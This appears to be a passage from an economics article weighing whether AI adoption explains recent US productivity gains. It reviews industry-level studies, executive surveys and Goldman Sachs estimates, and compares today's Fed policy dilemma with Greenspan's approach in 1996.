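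However, many of those industries were already growing quickly before AI. Çakır Melek and Miller found that AI adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although fewer manufacturers use AI. This comparison only approximates Peng's test, because an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth.

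Syverson ran a similar comparison with data up to 2025. Sectors that used more AI had larger increases in their contributions, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. One reason is retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms use AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong. Syverson calls this "thin statistical ice", since anyone can strengthen a result by dropping a case that doesn't fit.

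McAfee expected AI to revive productivity growth in retail. Growth has revived there, but retailers use so little AI that it probably has another cause. Retail and agriculture, neither of which is among the sectors Peng would watch, led the major industries in TFP growth in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025).

Information and professional services come closest to passing her test. Along with retail and real estate, they contributed most to national productivity growth both in the 2010s and from mid-2022 to mid-2025, and the four sectors' contributions nearly doubled on average. The gains within information and professional services came mainly from data processing and hosting, publishing (which includes software), computer systems design and miscellaneous professional services.

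Several of these industries make or host AI. Their productivity can rise because customers are buying more AI, much as computer makers' productivity rose in the 1990s, so the rise is weak evidence that the customers are more productive. The gains are also concentrated in a few industries. The industries with the weakest growth, about 64% of the economy, together added nothing on balance.

Highfill and Samuels, who work at the BEA, compared industries with their own past more directly. Using data on 61 private industries, they tested whether growth changed more after 2021 in AI-intensive industries than in others. They counted a sector as AI-intensive if it was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022. Those sectors were information, professional services, real estate and leasing, company management, and education. The table shows average growth in percent a year, weighting every industry equally.

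| | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Output per hour, other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

AI-intensive industries gained 1.3 points a year in output per hour and 2.1 points in TFP relative to other industries. Almost all of the gain in output per hour comes from the slump in the other industries. Output per hour in the AI-intensive group grew barely faster than before, so the group would fail Peng's test on that measure, though it does better on TFP.

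The results depend heavily on which year's AI use is measured. When Highfill and Samuels used 2018 instead of 2022, finance and insurance entered the AI-intensive group and education left it. The relative gain in TFP fell from 2.1 points to 0.9, and the gain in output per hour fell from 1.3 to about 0.6. Neither gain was still statistically significant.

The 2022 ranking is closer to current use, but an industry that was doing well in 2022 may have had more money to spend on AI, in which case good productivity led to adoption and not the reverse. The 2018 ranking avoids that problem, but it identifies industries that were early to use an older kind of AI.

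The two groups differ only by education and by finance and insurance, so their results also allow a rough estimate for finance and insurance. For the results to differ this much, growth in output per hour in that sector must have been about 2 points a year lower in 2022–23 than before, unless education changed by an extraordinary amount. Interest rates rose steeply in those years, so the slowdown may have had nothing to do with AI. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so the study provides little evidence about generative AI under either ranking.

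In a more recent comparison, Soto and colleagues classed information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed to AI. Productivity seems to have grown faster in those industries than in less exposed ones, but the trends in all groups have been fairly steady. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap as an early sign of AI's effect.

Two of Peng's four sectors appear to have sped up, partly because they sell AI. There is no good evidence yet that the other two have. The most detailed industry figures stop in mid-2025, before agents such as Codex spread.

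### What executives report

Most executives do not credit AI with the recent pickup. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which Daly cites in her San Francisco Fed speech, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a little under 0.5 percentage points a year. If they are right, and the gain comes on top of current growth, it would be about two-thirds as large as the pickup since 2019.

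Salomé Baslandze, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, and her co-authors also surveyed senior executives, who perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers attribute the difference to "delayed output realizations", meaning the improvements have not yet produced sales. Executives may also be overestimating the gains. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

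In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Baslandze and her co-authors add that most firms using AI rent it from other companies, so they acquire little capital. Productivity gains at those firms should appear mainly as TFP, where the national figures are weakest. The survey found small net effects on employment, with larger cuts at bigger firms and a shift from routine clerical work toward skilled technical jobs.

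Executives also talk mostly about future gains. The St. Louis Fed found that when they mention AI and productivity together on calls with investors, about 95% of the sentences refer to gains still to come.

In March 2026, Goldman Sachs economists reported no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but they found a median gain of about 30% in two uses, customer support and software development. These findings are compatible if the two uses make up a small share of all work. Suppose they account for 3% of working hours, and every firm gets the full 30% and turns it into output. National productivity would rise by 0.9%, or 0.3 points a year if the gain took three years. The actual effect is probably smaller, because many firms have not adopted AI even for these jobs, and the 30% figure may be inflated by companies' greater willingness to publicize successes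 than disappointments.

### Why central bankers care

Central bankers can't wait years for clearer data on productivity growth, because it affects how fast wages can rise without pushing up prices. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit of output rose by 2.4%, The Tribune reports. Productivity grew by 2.1%, which implies that hourly pay and benefits rose by about 4.5%. If productivity had grown by only 1.5%, the same rise in pay would have increased unit labor costs by about 3%. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, so officials who believe the faster productivity growth will last have less reason to raise interest rates.

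Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, faced this problem in 1996. Inflation was a concern, the labor market was tightening, and standard models implied that interest rates should rise. Official figures showed little productivity growth, but Greenspan distrusted them because they did not fit the surge in computer investment. At a policy meeting that September, he argued that more detailed data showed productivity already picking up, and that this was helping to contain inflation despite strong wage growth.

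He also listened to what companies were telling the Fed. Retailers and wholesalers were using computers to hold less stock, and trucking firms were using GPS to make fewer empty trips. The Fed raised rates only once in the next two years, by a quarter of a point. Inflation stayed low, and revised data later showed that productivity growth had been accelerating when Greenspan said it was.

Central bankers who want to repeat Greenspan's success by treating AI the same way face different conditions. Computer prices were falling quickly in 1996, whereas building data centers is now pushing up the price of memory chips. AI could therefore add to inflation for some time before any productivity gains reduce it. The official figures are also better now than those Greenspan had to dismiss, but growth picked up before most firms were using AI, so a central banker who credits AI has to explain the timing.

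Daly worked at the San Francisco Fed in the 1990s, when its staff visited factories to look for the effects of computers. They were most struck that businesses were asking how to redesign production around computers. In February 2026 she recommended Greenspan's habit of looking for detailed evidence and talking to businesses, though she said his approach was not a playbook for AI. She has yet to find the same kind of redesign in banking. Banks save time and money by using AI to review loan documents and check finished applications. Daly likens this to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor without changing the factory floor.
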